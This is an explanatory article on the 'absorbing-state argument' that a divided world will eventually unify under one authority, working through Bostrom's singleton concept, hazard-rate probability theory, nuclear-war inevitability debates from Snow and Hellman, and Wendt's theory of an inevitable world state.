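# The absorbing-state argument for an eventual singleton

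## What is the absorbing-state argument, and who has made it?

The absorbing-state argument holds that humanity and its descendants, if divided among many independent powers, will almost certainly come under one supreme authority given enough time. To stay divided, the world has to avoid unification in every century, but unification needs to happen only once if nobody can undo it. Futurists call a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level a *singleton*. A *multipolar* world, such as the present one, has two or more powers, none of which can overrule all the others.

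In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. In each period (a year, say, or a century) a multipolar world has some chance of unification, whether by conquest, by agreement or by some other route.
2. That chance does not fade away as time passes.
3. Unification is permanent.
4. There is enough time, and nothing else ends the process first.

So a singleton is nearly certain.

The argument uses two technical ideas, which a drinking glass can illustrate. If a family uses the glass every day, the chance that it breaks today, given that it has survived until today, is its *hazard rate*. A new glass is unlikely to break on exactly its thousandth day, partly because the family may well have broken it before then. But the hazard rate on that day applies only to a glass that is still whole, and it may be the same as on the first day. Once broken, the glass stays broken, so "broken" is an *absorbing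 state*, a condition that a process can enter but never leave. Even a careful family will break the glass if they keep using it in the same way for long enough.

The glass example also shows how the argument can fail. If the family grew more careful every year and the risk shrank fast enough, the glass might never break (premise 2 fails). If someone could mend it perfectly each time, being broken would not be an absorbing state (premise 3 fails). A burglar might also steal the glass before it breaks (premise 4 fails).

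Premise 1 seems modest by comparison, and the argument as a whole requires no theory of why states unite and no direction in history. Empires growing and shrinking at random for a million years would be enough.

### What counts as a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the standard definition of a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Bostrom wrote that this agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

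A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that no other entity could thwart its plans. Bostrom also allowed for stranger cases. If all advanced cultures converged on the same values, those values and everyone who holds them would together form an "agency" in a broad sense. Another case is a self-enforcing moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can tell who complies, even people who dislike it benefit from joining, so it may become universal. If it is also prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole of world society, it is a singleton, even without a central government.

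Several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

Bostrom had been using the word for years by then. In *Singleton and programming*, a mailing-list post from November 1998, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for "a really good definition", though he was already using the phrase "singleton hypothesis". He wrote that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that the idea had more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind. A wasteful race to colonise space, of the kind the economist Robin Hanson had modelled, would be incompatible with a singleton.

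The wording of the definition affects how hard the premises are to defend. Its breadth makes premise 1 easier, since each additional form a singleton can take is another way for a multipolar world to end. The requirement that a singleton have the power to prevent all threats is harder to handle, because it can be read strictly or loosely. On a strict reading, a world empire that collapsed in civil war after eighty years never had that power, so it was never a singleton. Permanence then follows almost by definition, but unification becomes less likely in any given period, because conquering everybody is no longer enough. On a looser reading, the agency need only hold the power for the time being, so the empire was a singleton and permanence is a substantial claim that needs its own argument. Bostrom seems to have had something like the looser reading in mind, since he suggests only, in the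 2005 note, that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress internal challenges.

### Arguments from trend and mechanism

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He called it an open question and thought the hypothesis "more likely true than not". That is much weaker than "nearly certain", and his grounds are also different.

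One of Bostrom's arguments is historical. Humans have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to multinational organisations and regional alliances, and if that trend continues it ends in a singleton. The other is technological. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and artificial intelligence might make a singleton easier to create, and an agency with a decisive lead in some breakthrough technology could stop others from catching up. Bostrom noted that cryptography might work against at least the centralised kinds of singleton. Demand for a singleton might also grow, particularly after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. Bostrom does not argue here that a singleton will eventually form because it has repeated chances to do so.

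Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) took the trend further than Bostrom did. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, they computed an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight than tiny ones, and found that it has fallen exponentially over 5,000 years. Extrapolating the decline gives a single world state around the year 3700 if states are measured by area and around 5000 if by population. Combining these with estimates from the largest state's size gives a date of about 4600. They add that projections are not predictions. The absorbing-state argument cannot produce a date as this extrapolation does, but it does not rely on a past trend, whereas the extrapolation fails if the trend stops.

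In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi described a similar movement toward larger units but pointed out that no single state has ever ruled the whole world. This counts somewhat against both arguments. For the absorbing-state argument, it is evidence that the chance of a singleton forming in any given period has been low so far, but it doesn't show how low, or what the chance is now.

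A closer relative comes from international relations, where the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable. Jebari and Adler (2025) summarise his case in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. Individuals and groups struggle for recognition as equals, sometimes at the expense of their own security, and only a world state can guarantee that recognition to everyone. Any other system eventually breaks down under the struggle. The pressure therefore continues until the world reaches a single stable end point, though there may be reversals along the way. This resembles an absorbing state, but Wendt derives it from a theory of what people want. Anyone who doubts that theory has no reason to accept his conclusion, whereas the four premises are neutral about motives.

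### The repeated chance in print

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman came closest to stating the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023; Assadi cites a 2022 version). The report is mainly about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make extremely durable institutions feasible. A short section discusses how likely such durability is. They write that if there is "some fixed probability of entering a stable state every year", one should expect societies to end up in one over a long enough time. They consider this a solid reason to think that society will eventually stabilise some of its features.

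The first two premises both appear there, since the chance is yearly and stays fixed. The word "stable" implies permanence, but only approximately, because a very stable feature is defined as one with a very high probability of persisting for a very long time.

In their next sentence, they address the worry that the yearly chance might shrink. If many stable states are reasonably likely today but all of them later become permanently very unlikely, they argue, then the world has stabilised at least minimally, because it has become fixed in avoiding those states. This is a neat point about stability in general, but it does not support the conclusion that a singleton will eventually form. A world where unification had become permanently improbable would have stabilised as a multipolar world.

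In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use *lock-in* for an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. One of their examples is human extinction. Another is a future in which many independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. That future is locked in, but it is very far from a singleton. They also don't think that stability requires a singleton. They assume a dominant institution in parts of their analysis to show that stability is feasible at least in that case, but they find it plausible that the world's values could settle by default without one if several conditions held together. These conditions include technological maturity, the point at which essentially every important technology has been invented, and the end of human ageing.

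So the step from "some stable state" to "a singleton" needs a further premise. It could be that division is never stable or, more weakly, that unification is so much more likely than the other end points that it will usually come first. The authors assert neither premise, and their discussion of probability doesn't directly support either.

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik illustrates the same idea with a golf ball. If the ball rolls around a course at random for a very long time, it might eventually drop into a hole and stay there until an external force knocks it out or somebody destroys the course. Tomasik adds that the ball may never fall in, or may be easy to knock out again. Those caveats bear directly on premises 2 and 3. The destruction of the course bears on premise 4 if it happens while the ball is still rolling.

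The hole in Tomasik's golf-ball analogy stands for *goal preservation* rather than world government. An agent or civilisation achieves goal preservation when it has stopped its goals from drifting except in ways it approves of. Tomasik mentions as a real possibility that a world government might form and its values might still evolve as the society beneath it changed. He is undecided on the main question, but leans toward the view that goal preservation is hard to achieve. The golf-ball analogy is a consideration in favour of eventual goal preservation, but about as much of the essay supports the other side.

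The one-way premise also appears without the premise that a singleton has repeated chances to form. *Paths to singleton*, an outline of how AI might come to control the future, states that multipolar situations can become singletons and that singletons are always stable. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes a singleton's dominance only as difficult to overturn, while a multipolar outcome could still lead to a singleton later, for example through shifts of power among AI developers or among the machines. Over very long periods, even a singleton that is difficult to overturn might be overturned.

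None of these texts contains all four premises with a singleton as the conclusion. The argument is better understood as a reconstruction that takes the singleton as an end state from Bostrom and its form of inference from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who used it for something more general.

### Forming, lasting and coming soon

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a singleton will eventually form, that it will be permanent, and that it will come soon. Evidence for one may not support the others. A 2019 forum post, *babbling on singleton governance*, combines them within a few lines, suggesting that a singleton is perhaps unavoidable, easy to stay locked into, and perhaps likely in the near future.

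Assadi uses an example to show that a singleton could form without lasting. A world government could rule for a million years and then dissolve into competing states, having governed for only a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth ceases to support life. The claim that a singleton will form does not depend on Premise 3. If the chance of unification never fades and nothing else intervenes, the world will almost certainly unite eventually, even if every singleton falls apart within a decade. Permanence is needed for the stronger conclusion that the far future will come under one authority and stay there. "A singleton is nearly certain" can mean either conclusion, but the stronger one makes the argument interesting.

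Jebari and Adler need all three claims, or similar ones, and they handle each separately. They want to show that the risk of human extinction will fall permanently within a few centuries, and they expect a "world system of governance" to reduce it. This is a looser notion than a singleton, since it includes a close union of states like the European Union. They argue that such a system is likely to emerge, then consider separately the objections that it might be unstable and that it might come too late. Timing matters to their argument because a constant extinction risk of one in six per century would accumulate to 84% over a thousand years. To argue that the system would arrive within centuries, they have to add further evidence, such as the growth of world trade from about 25% of global GDP in 1972 to about 63% in 2022.

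The absorbing-state argument does not predict when a singleton will form. Premise 2 requires only that the yearly chance does not fade, whatever its size. One in a million would satisfy it as well as one in a hundred, though the expected wait would be ten thousand times longer. Bertrand Russell did set a deadline. Robin Hanson, in *Is World Government Inevitable?*, quotes Russell's 1950 essay, which predicted that, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: the end of human life, a reversion to barbarism, or the unification of the world under one government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of them happened, which counts against Russell's timing but hardly against Hanson's own view that world government is very likely in the long run. Hanson's view is also harder to test, because no finite period of continued division could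 refute it outright.

Discussions of AI have mostly been about the near term. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Beren Millidge observes that most of them, at least until recently, assumed a singleton, usually because the first AI able to improve itself would race ahead of every rival. On Millidge's analysis, this requires the AI to double its capability in much less time than its nearest competitor needs to catch up. If the race is close and the doublings are slow, no singleton forms, and the multipolar world still faces whatever chance of unification later periods bring. Expecting a stable outcome soon also doesn't require expecting a singleton. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts the chance of a stable outcome by the end of 2031 at about 50%, but it counts a lasting balance among several powers and an existential catastrophe as stable, as well as the dominance of one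 nation.

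## What does the probability theory prove?

The chances of unification in each future period determine the probability that a singleton eventually forms. Nobody can estimate those chances with any confidence, but the arithmetic still shows how they would have to behave over time for a singleton to be certain. Premise 2, that the chance does not fade away, is slightly the wrong condition for this.

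### A constant chance

The simplest case is a multipolar world with the same chance p of unifying in every century. The probability that it is still divided is 1 − p after one century and (1 − p)^n after n centuries. If p is above zero, this probability shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the chance that a singleton has formed approaches 100%.

If p is 1% per century, the world still has about a 90% chance of being divided after ten centuries. The chance that a singleton has formed reaches 50% after 69 centuries and 99% after 459. Lowering p to 0.1% only delays these milestones, to 693 and 4,603 centuries.

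The calculation assumes that the 1% hazard rate stays constant, but there is no obvious reason why Bronze Age kingdoms and nuclear powers should have had the same chance of uniting the world. Centuries don't have to be independent like coin tosses, because a hazard rate already includes any influence of earlier centuries on later ones.

### A chance that varies

So let the rate change. Call it p_1 in the first century, p_2 in the second, and p_k in century k. The chance that the world is still divided after n centuries is now the product

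(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

If any single p_k equals 1, unification is certain in that century. Otherwise, the product goes to zero exactly when the sum p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + … grows without limit.

The proof starts from the fact that 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x) for any number x. The product is therefore never larger than e raised to minus the sum of the rates. If the sum grows without limit, this bound goes to zero, and so does the product. If the sum is finite, the rates after some century add up to less than one half. The chance of unification in at least one of those later centuries can't exceed the sum of their rates, so a world still divided at that point has a better than even chance of staying divided for ever. There is some chance that the world will still be divided then, because none of the earlier rates is 1.

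The running total of the rates is the *cumulative hazard*, H. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the continuous-time version, in which the chance of survival is exactly e^(−H). This formula is also a good approximation for rates per century when they are small. A singleton is as likely as not when H reaches about 0.69, and 99% likely when H reaches about 4.6. At 1% per century, H grows by 0.01 each century, so it takes roughly 460 centuries to reach 4.6.

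A singleton may never form even if the chance of one forming never reaches zero. The table compares the constant rate with three falling rates that never reach zero.

| Chance of unification in century k | First four centuries | Sum over all centuries | Singleton within 100 centuries | Singleton ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | infinite | 63% | 100% |
| 1/(k+1) | 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% | infinite | 99% | 100% |
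| 1/(k+1)^2 | 25%, 11%, 6%, 4% | about 0.64 | 49.5% | 50% |
| 1%, halving every century | 1%, 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% | 0.02 | 2% | 2% |

With a rate of 1/(k+1), the chance of continued division is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 1/(n+1) after n centuries. That goes to zero, so a singleton is certain even though the rate itself fades away to nothing. (It may take a while. The average wait is infinite, because a few histories stay divided for so enormously long.)

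If the rate is squared, to 1/(k+1)^2, the chance of continued division after n centuries is (n+2)/(2n+2), which falls toward one half but never below it. In half of all histories, then, no singleton ever forms, even though one could have formed in any century. If the rate instead starts at 1% and halves every century, a singleton forms in only about 2% of histories, and in about half of those it forms in the first century.

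Any rate that falls by a fixed proportion each period behaves like this. *Survival Strategies* (2008), on keeping things such as stored data intact over very long periods, shows that if each year's risk is 0.6 times the previous year's, the chance of surviving for ever is the same as the chance of surviving two and a half years at the original risk. If the risk halves each year, the equivalent is two years, which is where the 2% in the table comes from.

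The same work points to a practical way to produce such a fall. Adding one independent copy of the data each year is enough. Suppose a hard drive has a 10% chance of failing in a year and the owner replaces every drive that fails. The chance of losing all the data is 10% in the first year with one copy, 1% in the second with two, and 0.1% in the third with three. If the owner keeps adding a copy each year, the risk never reaches zero, but the data have about an 89% chance of lasting forever.

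So premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs, since unification could still be certain eventually even if its chance in each period fell toward zero. The exact premise needed is that the cumulative hazard grows without limit, which a chance that is never zero doesn't guarantee. A rate that always stays above some fixed positive number, however small, is enough, because adding the same number over and over gives a total without limit.

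That premise is entirely about the distant future, because any finite stretch of history, however long, adds only a finite amount to the sum. Even a historian who knew the exact chance of unification in every past century would not know whether a singleton was certain, since the chance could stay constant from now on or halve every century. Past rates can support the premise only if combined with a reason to think the future will resemble the past, or with a theory of what makes powers unite.

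### When nobody knows the rate

Suppose somebody gives 80% credence to a singleton forming at a constant rate of 1% per century and 20% to a rate that starts at 1% and halves every century. The constant rate makes an eventual singleton certain, while the halving rate gives it a 2% chance, so the overall chance is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 80%. The chance is already about 80% over the next thousand centuries, and extending the period to a billion centuries barely raises it.

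The probability of an eventual singleton is exactly 1 only for someone who gives no credence to a finite cumulative hazard. Anyone else has to average over the possibilities, and can call a singleton nearly certain only if they are nearly certain that the hazards add up either without limit or to a large total. Doubt about this lowers the probability, however long the period considered.

The person in the example should also change their mind as time passes. Both hypotheses give the same chance of a singleton in the first century, so they learn nothing from that century. After that, each further divided century is a little more likely if the rate is halving. Their credence in the constant rate falls slowly at first, from 80% to 79% after ten divided centuries. It is about 60% after a hundred centuries, 50% after 140, and 4% after 459. If the world is still divided at that point, they should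 think that a singleton will probably never form, even though they began by thinking it 80% likely. The original forecast wasn't a mistake, because most histories with the constant rate would have produced a singleton by then, and this person is living in one of the histories that didn't.

Their estimate of the chance of unification in the next century falls accordingly, from 1% at the start to about 0.6% after a hundred centuries and 0.04% after 459. In general, the hazard rate of a mixture is the average of its component rates, each weighted by the probability that it is the true one given survival so far. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026), a statistical paper about a two-component mixture, gives the formula and shows that the overall hazard can consequently fall even while the hazard of one component is rising.

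Ord uses the same mathematics to explain the *Lindy effect*, the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Ord shows that the effect also appears when the hazard rate is constant but unknown, because each year of survival is evidence against the higher rates. The hazard rate therefore need not fall as a thing ages, although people often take the effect to mean that it does.

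He starts with an old problem of Pierre-Simon Laplace's. An urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions, and somebody repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. If every proportion was equally likely to begin with, and the first n balls were all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n+2). If each draw is a century and a black ball is unification, the estimated chance of unification in the next century is 1/2 before any evidence, 1/3 after one divided century, 1/4 after two, and 1% after 98. Those are the rates in the second row of the table, so a singleton is still certain. The estimate falls toward zero because the observer is learning that the rate is low, but any constant rate above zero eventually leads to a singleton.

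A falling estimate therefore doesn't hurt the argument in Laplace's case, but it does in the 80/20 case. In Laplace's case, the observer considers only constant rates and gives no credence to a rate of exactly zero. In the 80/20 case, the observer gives real credence to a path on which the hazards add up to almost nothing, and that path comes to hold most of the observer's credence as centuries pass with the world still divided. Ord notes that if the observer were sure the rate was constant and above some floor, the Lindy effect would fade with time, because the estimate couldn't fall below the floor.

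Ord distinguishes evidential change, in which we learn that a thing was robust all along, from causal change, in which it becomes more robust. A radioactive atom of an unknown isotope is a purely evidential case. The longer it lasts, the longer an observer should expect it to last, though the atom itself has not changed. The two kinds of change are hard to tell apart for the world of states, because a long record of division could mean either that unification has always been unlikely or that something is making it steadily less likely. Only causal change can make the cumulative hazard finite. Ord points out that repeated experiments on a single object would distinguish the two, but nobody can rerun world history.

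Researchers face the same difficulty with AI agents, even though they have many trials. In 2025 Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task (counting the minutes a human would need), and in 2026 he concluded that the chance probably falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that results from many tasks can't show this. If each task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others, the agents that haven't failed by the later stages will mostly be working on easy tasks, so the hazard will seem to fall when the results are pooled.

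Even if the hazard rate does fall, the agent may still be certain to fail eventually. In one analysis, the curves fitted to the leading models have a cumulative hazard that grows roughly as time raised to a power between 0.6 and 0.9. That total grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so the probability of failure approaches 1 as the task gets longer.

Another case lies between a fixed rate and a steadily falling one. Ord describes a mechanism, suggested by the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a thing's robustness moves up and down at random, with no tendency either way, until it drops below a threshold and the thing ends. The concentration of power in the world might change in this way. Reaching the threshold is certain, but the wait can be very long. At any point, the median time remaining is three times the time already elapsed. If there were even a slight constant drift away from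 the threshold, there would be some chance of never reaching it.

### Snow and Hellman on nuclear war

People have used arguments of this form to predict nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling (2005) said in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow had warned in 1960 that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their armaments. Schelling noted that more than four decades had since passed without a nuclear war.

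Snow's own address, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, was more careful. He wrote that scientists know "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough different states make enough bombs, some will blow up through accident, folly or madness. He did not use the phrase "mathematical certainty". His deadline of ten years at most for some of the bombs to go off applied to one scenario, in which there was no agreement to stop nuclear tests, the American and Soviet arms race accelerated, and China and several other countries had stocks of bombs within six years.

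So Snow was assuming a rising rate, with more weapons in more hands every year. His statistical truth can support the claim that a bomb will go off eventually, but his ten-year deadline also depends on the yearly probability, which he didn't give. If that probability were constant, it would have to be about 37% for an explosion within ten years to be 99% likely.

His conditions were only partly met. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to ban all tests except those underground. By 1970 no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident or in war since Nagasaki. That is strong evidence against a yearly chance near 37%, but hardly any against the claim about eventual use.

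Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer and one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, did use the phrase "mathematical certainty". In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), he drew the world as a diagram with two states, "armed defense" and "global war". Before nuclear weapons, arrows ran both ways between them, since the world entered global war in 1914 and 1939 and left it in 1918 and 1945. After nuclear weapons, he argued, people should plan on the assumption that there is no way back, which makes global war an absorbing state. His argument has the same structure as the singleton argument, with war in place of unification.

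Hellman then claimed that global war is inevitable however small the chance of entering it, "so long as it stays bigger than zero". His illustrations are repeated coin tosses in which the player dies at the first head, and Russian roulette, in which the chance of death is about 67% within six pulls of the trigger and 97% within twenty. In both games the chance of death is the same each time, and his arithmetic is right. But he was wrong to add that it makes no difference if the probability varies with time. If the gun still held only one bullet but gained chambers fast enough between pulls, the player could pull the trigger forever and have a good chance of never dying.

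Later in the 1980s, Hellman wrote in the chapter *Nuclear War* that cutting the world's 50,000 nuclear weapons to 25,000 would not change the inevitability of nuclear war. He was right if the yearly risk stays constant after the cut, since a single cut only lengthens the expected wait. But war is not inevitable if the risk keeps falling fast enough. *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), by the political scientist Joseph Nye in The Strategist, includes the abolitionist argument that even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero. That is true, but the total risk for all time would be at most twice the risk in the first year. Nye also quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the chance for all time is 5%.

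Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) had already worked through this kind of model in *The Probability of Nuclear War*. They found that if the yearly risk falls by a constant factor, the eventual probability of war is below 1 whatever the starting probability. If the risk doesn't fall, the eventual probability goes to 1, and it also goes to 1 if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate. For example, if the risk falls by 50% in the first year, 25% in the second, 12.5% in the third and so on, it never stops falling but levels off at about 29% of its starting value. Because the yearly risk stays above that level, the cumulative probability of war still goes to 1.

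Hellman's chapter begins with a gambling example that also applies to singletons. A gambler who doubles the bet after every loss is sure to come out ahead eventually, but only with unlimited funds. With any finite sum, there is a small chance of losing everything. Similarly, a singleton is certain to arise "eventually" only if time is unlimited. Hellman also thought war could be avoided. In 1985 he proposed adding another absorbing state to the diagram, a "world beyond war", and reaching it before a war happened.

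Nye objected to the coin-toss argument on the grounds that the odds are interdependent. The Cuban missile crisis made nuclear war more likely in 1962 and, for that reason, less likely in 1963. This is a good objection to constant rates, but it isn't enough to refute inevitability. If every crisis made leaders cautious and the caution then wore off, the rate would rise and fall forever, and its sum over time would still grow without limit. For war not to be inevitable, the rate must fall fast enough and the decline must last.

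Schelling credited much of the non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo that might last, and he thought each year without use had strengthened it. In 1964 President Johnson appealed to nineteen years in which no nation had used the atom against another. Schelling thought that by the time of the Soviet war in Afghanistan, using nuclear weapons there was close to unthinkable. In Ord's terms, the strengthening of the taboo would be a causal fall in the rate. But Schelling also warned that the taboo might not survive, and he didn't argue that the risk was falling fast enough for its total to be finite.

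In his more recent *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman explicitly assumes a constant rate, in what he calls a time-invariant model, while saying that the real risk has varied a great deal. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence. He uses a constant rate because nobody knows when the next dangerous period will come. That makes it sensible to average over crises within a lifetime, which is mostly how he uses the model, but it is a weak reason to rule out a long-term trend. By 2022 he was changing the rate himself. He wrote in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the world had been playing Russian roulette about once every fifteen years before the war in Ukraine and was now playing once a year.

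Hellman puts the risk of nuclear war at around 1% a year and thinks that 66 years without one make a risk above 10% unlikely. The arithmetic supports his upper limit, since the chance of getting through 66 years at a constant 10% is only about one in a thousand. That chance is about 52% at a constant 1%, and about 95% on Garwin's path, where the risk starts at 1% and falls by a fifth each year. So the 66 years favour Garwin's path over the constant 1% by less than two to one, even though nuclear war is certain in the long run at the constant rate and has only a 5% chance of ever happening on Garwin's path.

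## How likely is unification in any one period?

No singleton has ever existed, so counting past cases can only put an upper limit on the chance of unification. States have existed for about fifty centuries. If the chance of unification had been p in each century, the chance of fifty centuries without it would be (1 − p)^50, which drops to 5% when p is about 6%. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 6% per century, and the lower limit is zero.

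Fifty centuries without unification are consistent with a wide range of rates. If the chance of unification were 1% per century, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in that time. If it were one in a million per century, seeing none would be almost certain. The record therefore favours the lower rate by less than two to one, even though that rate is ten thousand times smaller.

Even the 6% limit counts ancient centuries as trials, although no state could have ruled the world then. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman remark that world government has not been feasible for long, and Assadi writes that the technology for a world government able to solve global coordination problems didn't exist for most of history. If world rule has been feasible for only two centuries, the upper limit rises to 78%. If we count only from 1945, when nuclear weapons arrived, we can't rule out even 97%. Laplace's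 rule is just as sensitive, since it gives about 2% for the next century after fifty trials and 25% after two. The result depends almost entirely on the start date, and choosing that date takes a judgement about technology.

Near misses might provide some evidence. Jebari and Adler think the British Empire came closest to global hegemony, but note that it struggled to exert decisive military control over other major powers far from Europe. If that was the closest any state came, the chance of unification was probably low in the nineteenth century. It could be quite different now, and an estimate for the present has to start from the ways unification could happen.

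### Merger, growth and weapons

Assadi distinguishes voluntary merger from conquest, though he expects any real case to mix the two. Unification needs only one route to succeed, so small chances on several routes roughly add together.

In a voluntary merger, national elites hand power to global bodies, gradually or all at once. Existing bodies mostly have no force of their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are building weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Assadi thinks global bodies would become a world government once they could directly enforce their decisions, though people might not notice when that happened. He isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789. He also finds it much easier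 to imagine nearly every country joining than all of them, and a single well-armed holdout would prevent a singleton.

The pressure to merge could also come from an unexpected source. Assadi imagines a forecaster in the year 600 who wonders whether one state will ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa. The forecaster would naturally compare the Persians with the Byzantines and miss the rise of Islam. So a survey of today's candidates probably understates the chance of unification. It may also understate the obstacles, since a new ideology can break up empires, as nationalism did with the colonial ones.

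Conquest becomes easier if one country's economy grows much faster than the others'. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country that already has 15%, roughly the position of China or the United States, to something like 95%. But that country would have to outgrow the rest of the world about 108-fold, whereas Britain outgrew it about 17-fold. Repeating Britain's performance would give the country about 76% of world output, still a larger share than any state has ever had.

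The gap could also open because rivals stop growing, and Assadi points out that stagnation has been normal for most of history. But even if the rest of the world didn't grow at all, a country growing at 2% a year would take about 236 years to get from 15% to 95%.

Even 95% of world output might not be enough to conquer the rest. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. A coalition with 5% of world output might hold off the rest in the same way. New weapons could also make conquest possible without an economic gap. If one nuclear power learned to block missiles and the others didn't, Assadi thinks it might be able to conquer the world with its own missiles. If everyone learned to block them, the country with the best conventional forces might be able to do so instead.

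Bostrom adds communication technology, mind control and molecular nanotechnology to the inventions that might help a singleton form. But he allows that "enlightened resistance" could make a singleton less likely if the singleton's drawbacks and risks outweighed its benefits.

Some inventions could make unification either more or less likely. Assadi, following a standard account of war, treats it mostly as a failure of bargaining. Two states that agreed on who would probably win could divide the stakes accordingly and avoid the destruction. They often can't do this, because each side has information it dares not reveal, or because neither can bind itself to keep the deal. A reliable lie detector might help with the first problem, and so might a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. A country might use one to prove that its nuclear forces would survive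 a first strike without revealing how. These tools would make it easier to negotiate a world government, but they would also let independent states keep the peace without one, which would remove one of the main reasons to want one.

### Wendt's five stages

Wendt (2003) makes a much bolder claim about the rate in *Why a World State is Inevitable*. He guesses that a world state will emerge within one or two hundred years, but adds that his argument doesn't depend on this guess. By a world state he means a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their own armies, economies and cultures, but they could no longer decide for themselves whom to fight.

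Half of the argument is about weapons. Under *anarchy*, the absence of any authority above states, each state has to provide its own security. States with better weapons tend to win wars, and the others have to copy them or cease to exist. So war becomes more destructive over time, and states need to be larger and larger to protect their people. Wendt takes much of this from the political theorist Daniel Deudney, who compared states before nuclear weapons to billiard balls and states since then to eggs, which break easily.

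Wendt doesn't think weapons alone make a world state inevitable. Nuclear states can deter one another, so they may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Trust is also a problem. Everyone might be better off under a common power, but nobody can safely disarm before it exists, and its own soldiers would have to trust one another too.

The other half is the struggle for recognition as equals, which Wendt adapts from Hegel. An order that denies recognition to some of its members provokes resistance. It also doesn't fully satisfy its dominant members, because recognition means little to them when it comes from someone they regard as worthless.

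Wendt puts the two halves together in five stages, each of which except the last has a flaw that pushes the world onward:

| Stage | What states accept | Why it doesn't last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing: others are enemies without rights | One side conquers the other, or both wear themselves out |
| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, though limited war remains legitimate | People still die in wars that no longer threaten their state's existence |
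| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has to help the victim if a state turns aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can still leave and rearm |
| World state | A common authority over violence | (Wendt's end point) |

States can skip stages or slide back, but a stage they slide back to has the same flaw as before, so Wendt expects them to move forward again eventually.

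He admits that the great powers are the main obstacle. A country like the United States can safely ignore other people's demands for recognition, at least for a while. He expects this to become harder as destructive weapons spread to small states and groups, and as middle powers combine into new great powers.

Wendt calls a world state without equal recognition an empire, and he expects its subjects to try to break away. A conqueror could avoid this only by accepting the conquered as equals. So if Wendt is right, a sudden lead in growth or weapons might produce a singleton through conquest, but usually not a lasting one.

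In a talk at Hiram College, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) cited an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago. It now has fewer than 200. He finds it implausible that this process would stop at two states that balance each other forever. But the trend gives little support to his date for a world state. The number of units has halved about eleven and a half times, or once every 430 years. At that pace, 200 states would take another 3,300 years to become one. If the 600,000 units existed 3,000 years ago, as his 2003 article says, it would take about 2,000 years.

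His other evidence was the consolidation of the European Union and the growing habit among great powers of asking the United Nations to authorise their wars. He thought the Union seemed likely to consolidate further, even in defence, but British voters chose to leave it a year later. Wendt also counts decolonisation in his favour, although it increased the number of states, because subject peoples had to gain recognition before they could willingly join anything larger. This is a reasonable reading, but the theory is hard to test if both mergers and break-ups count as support for it.

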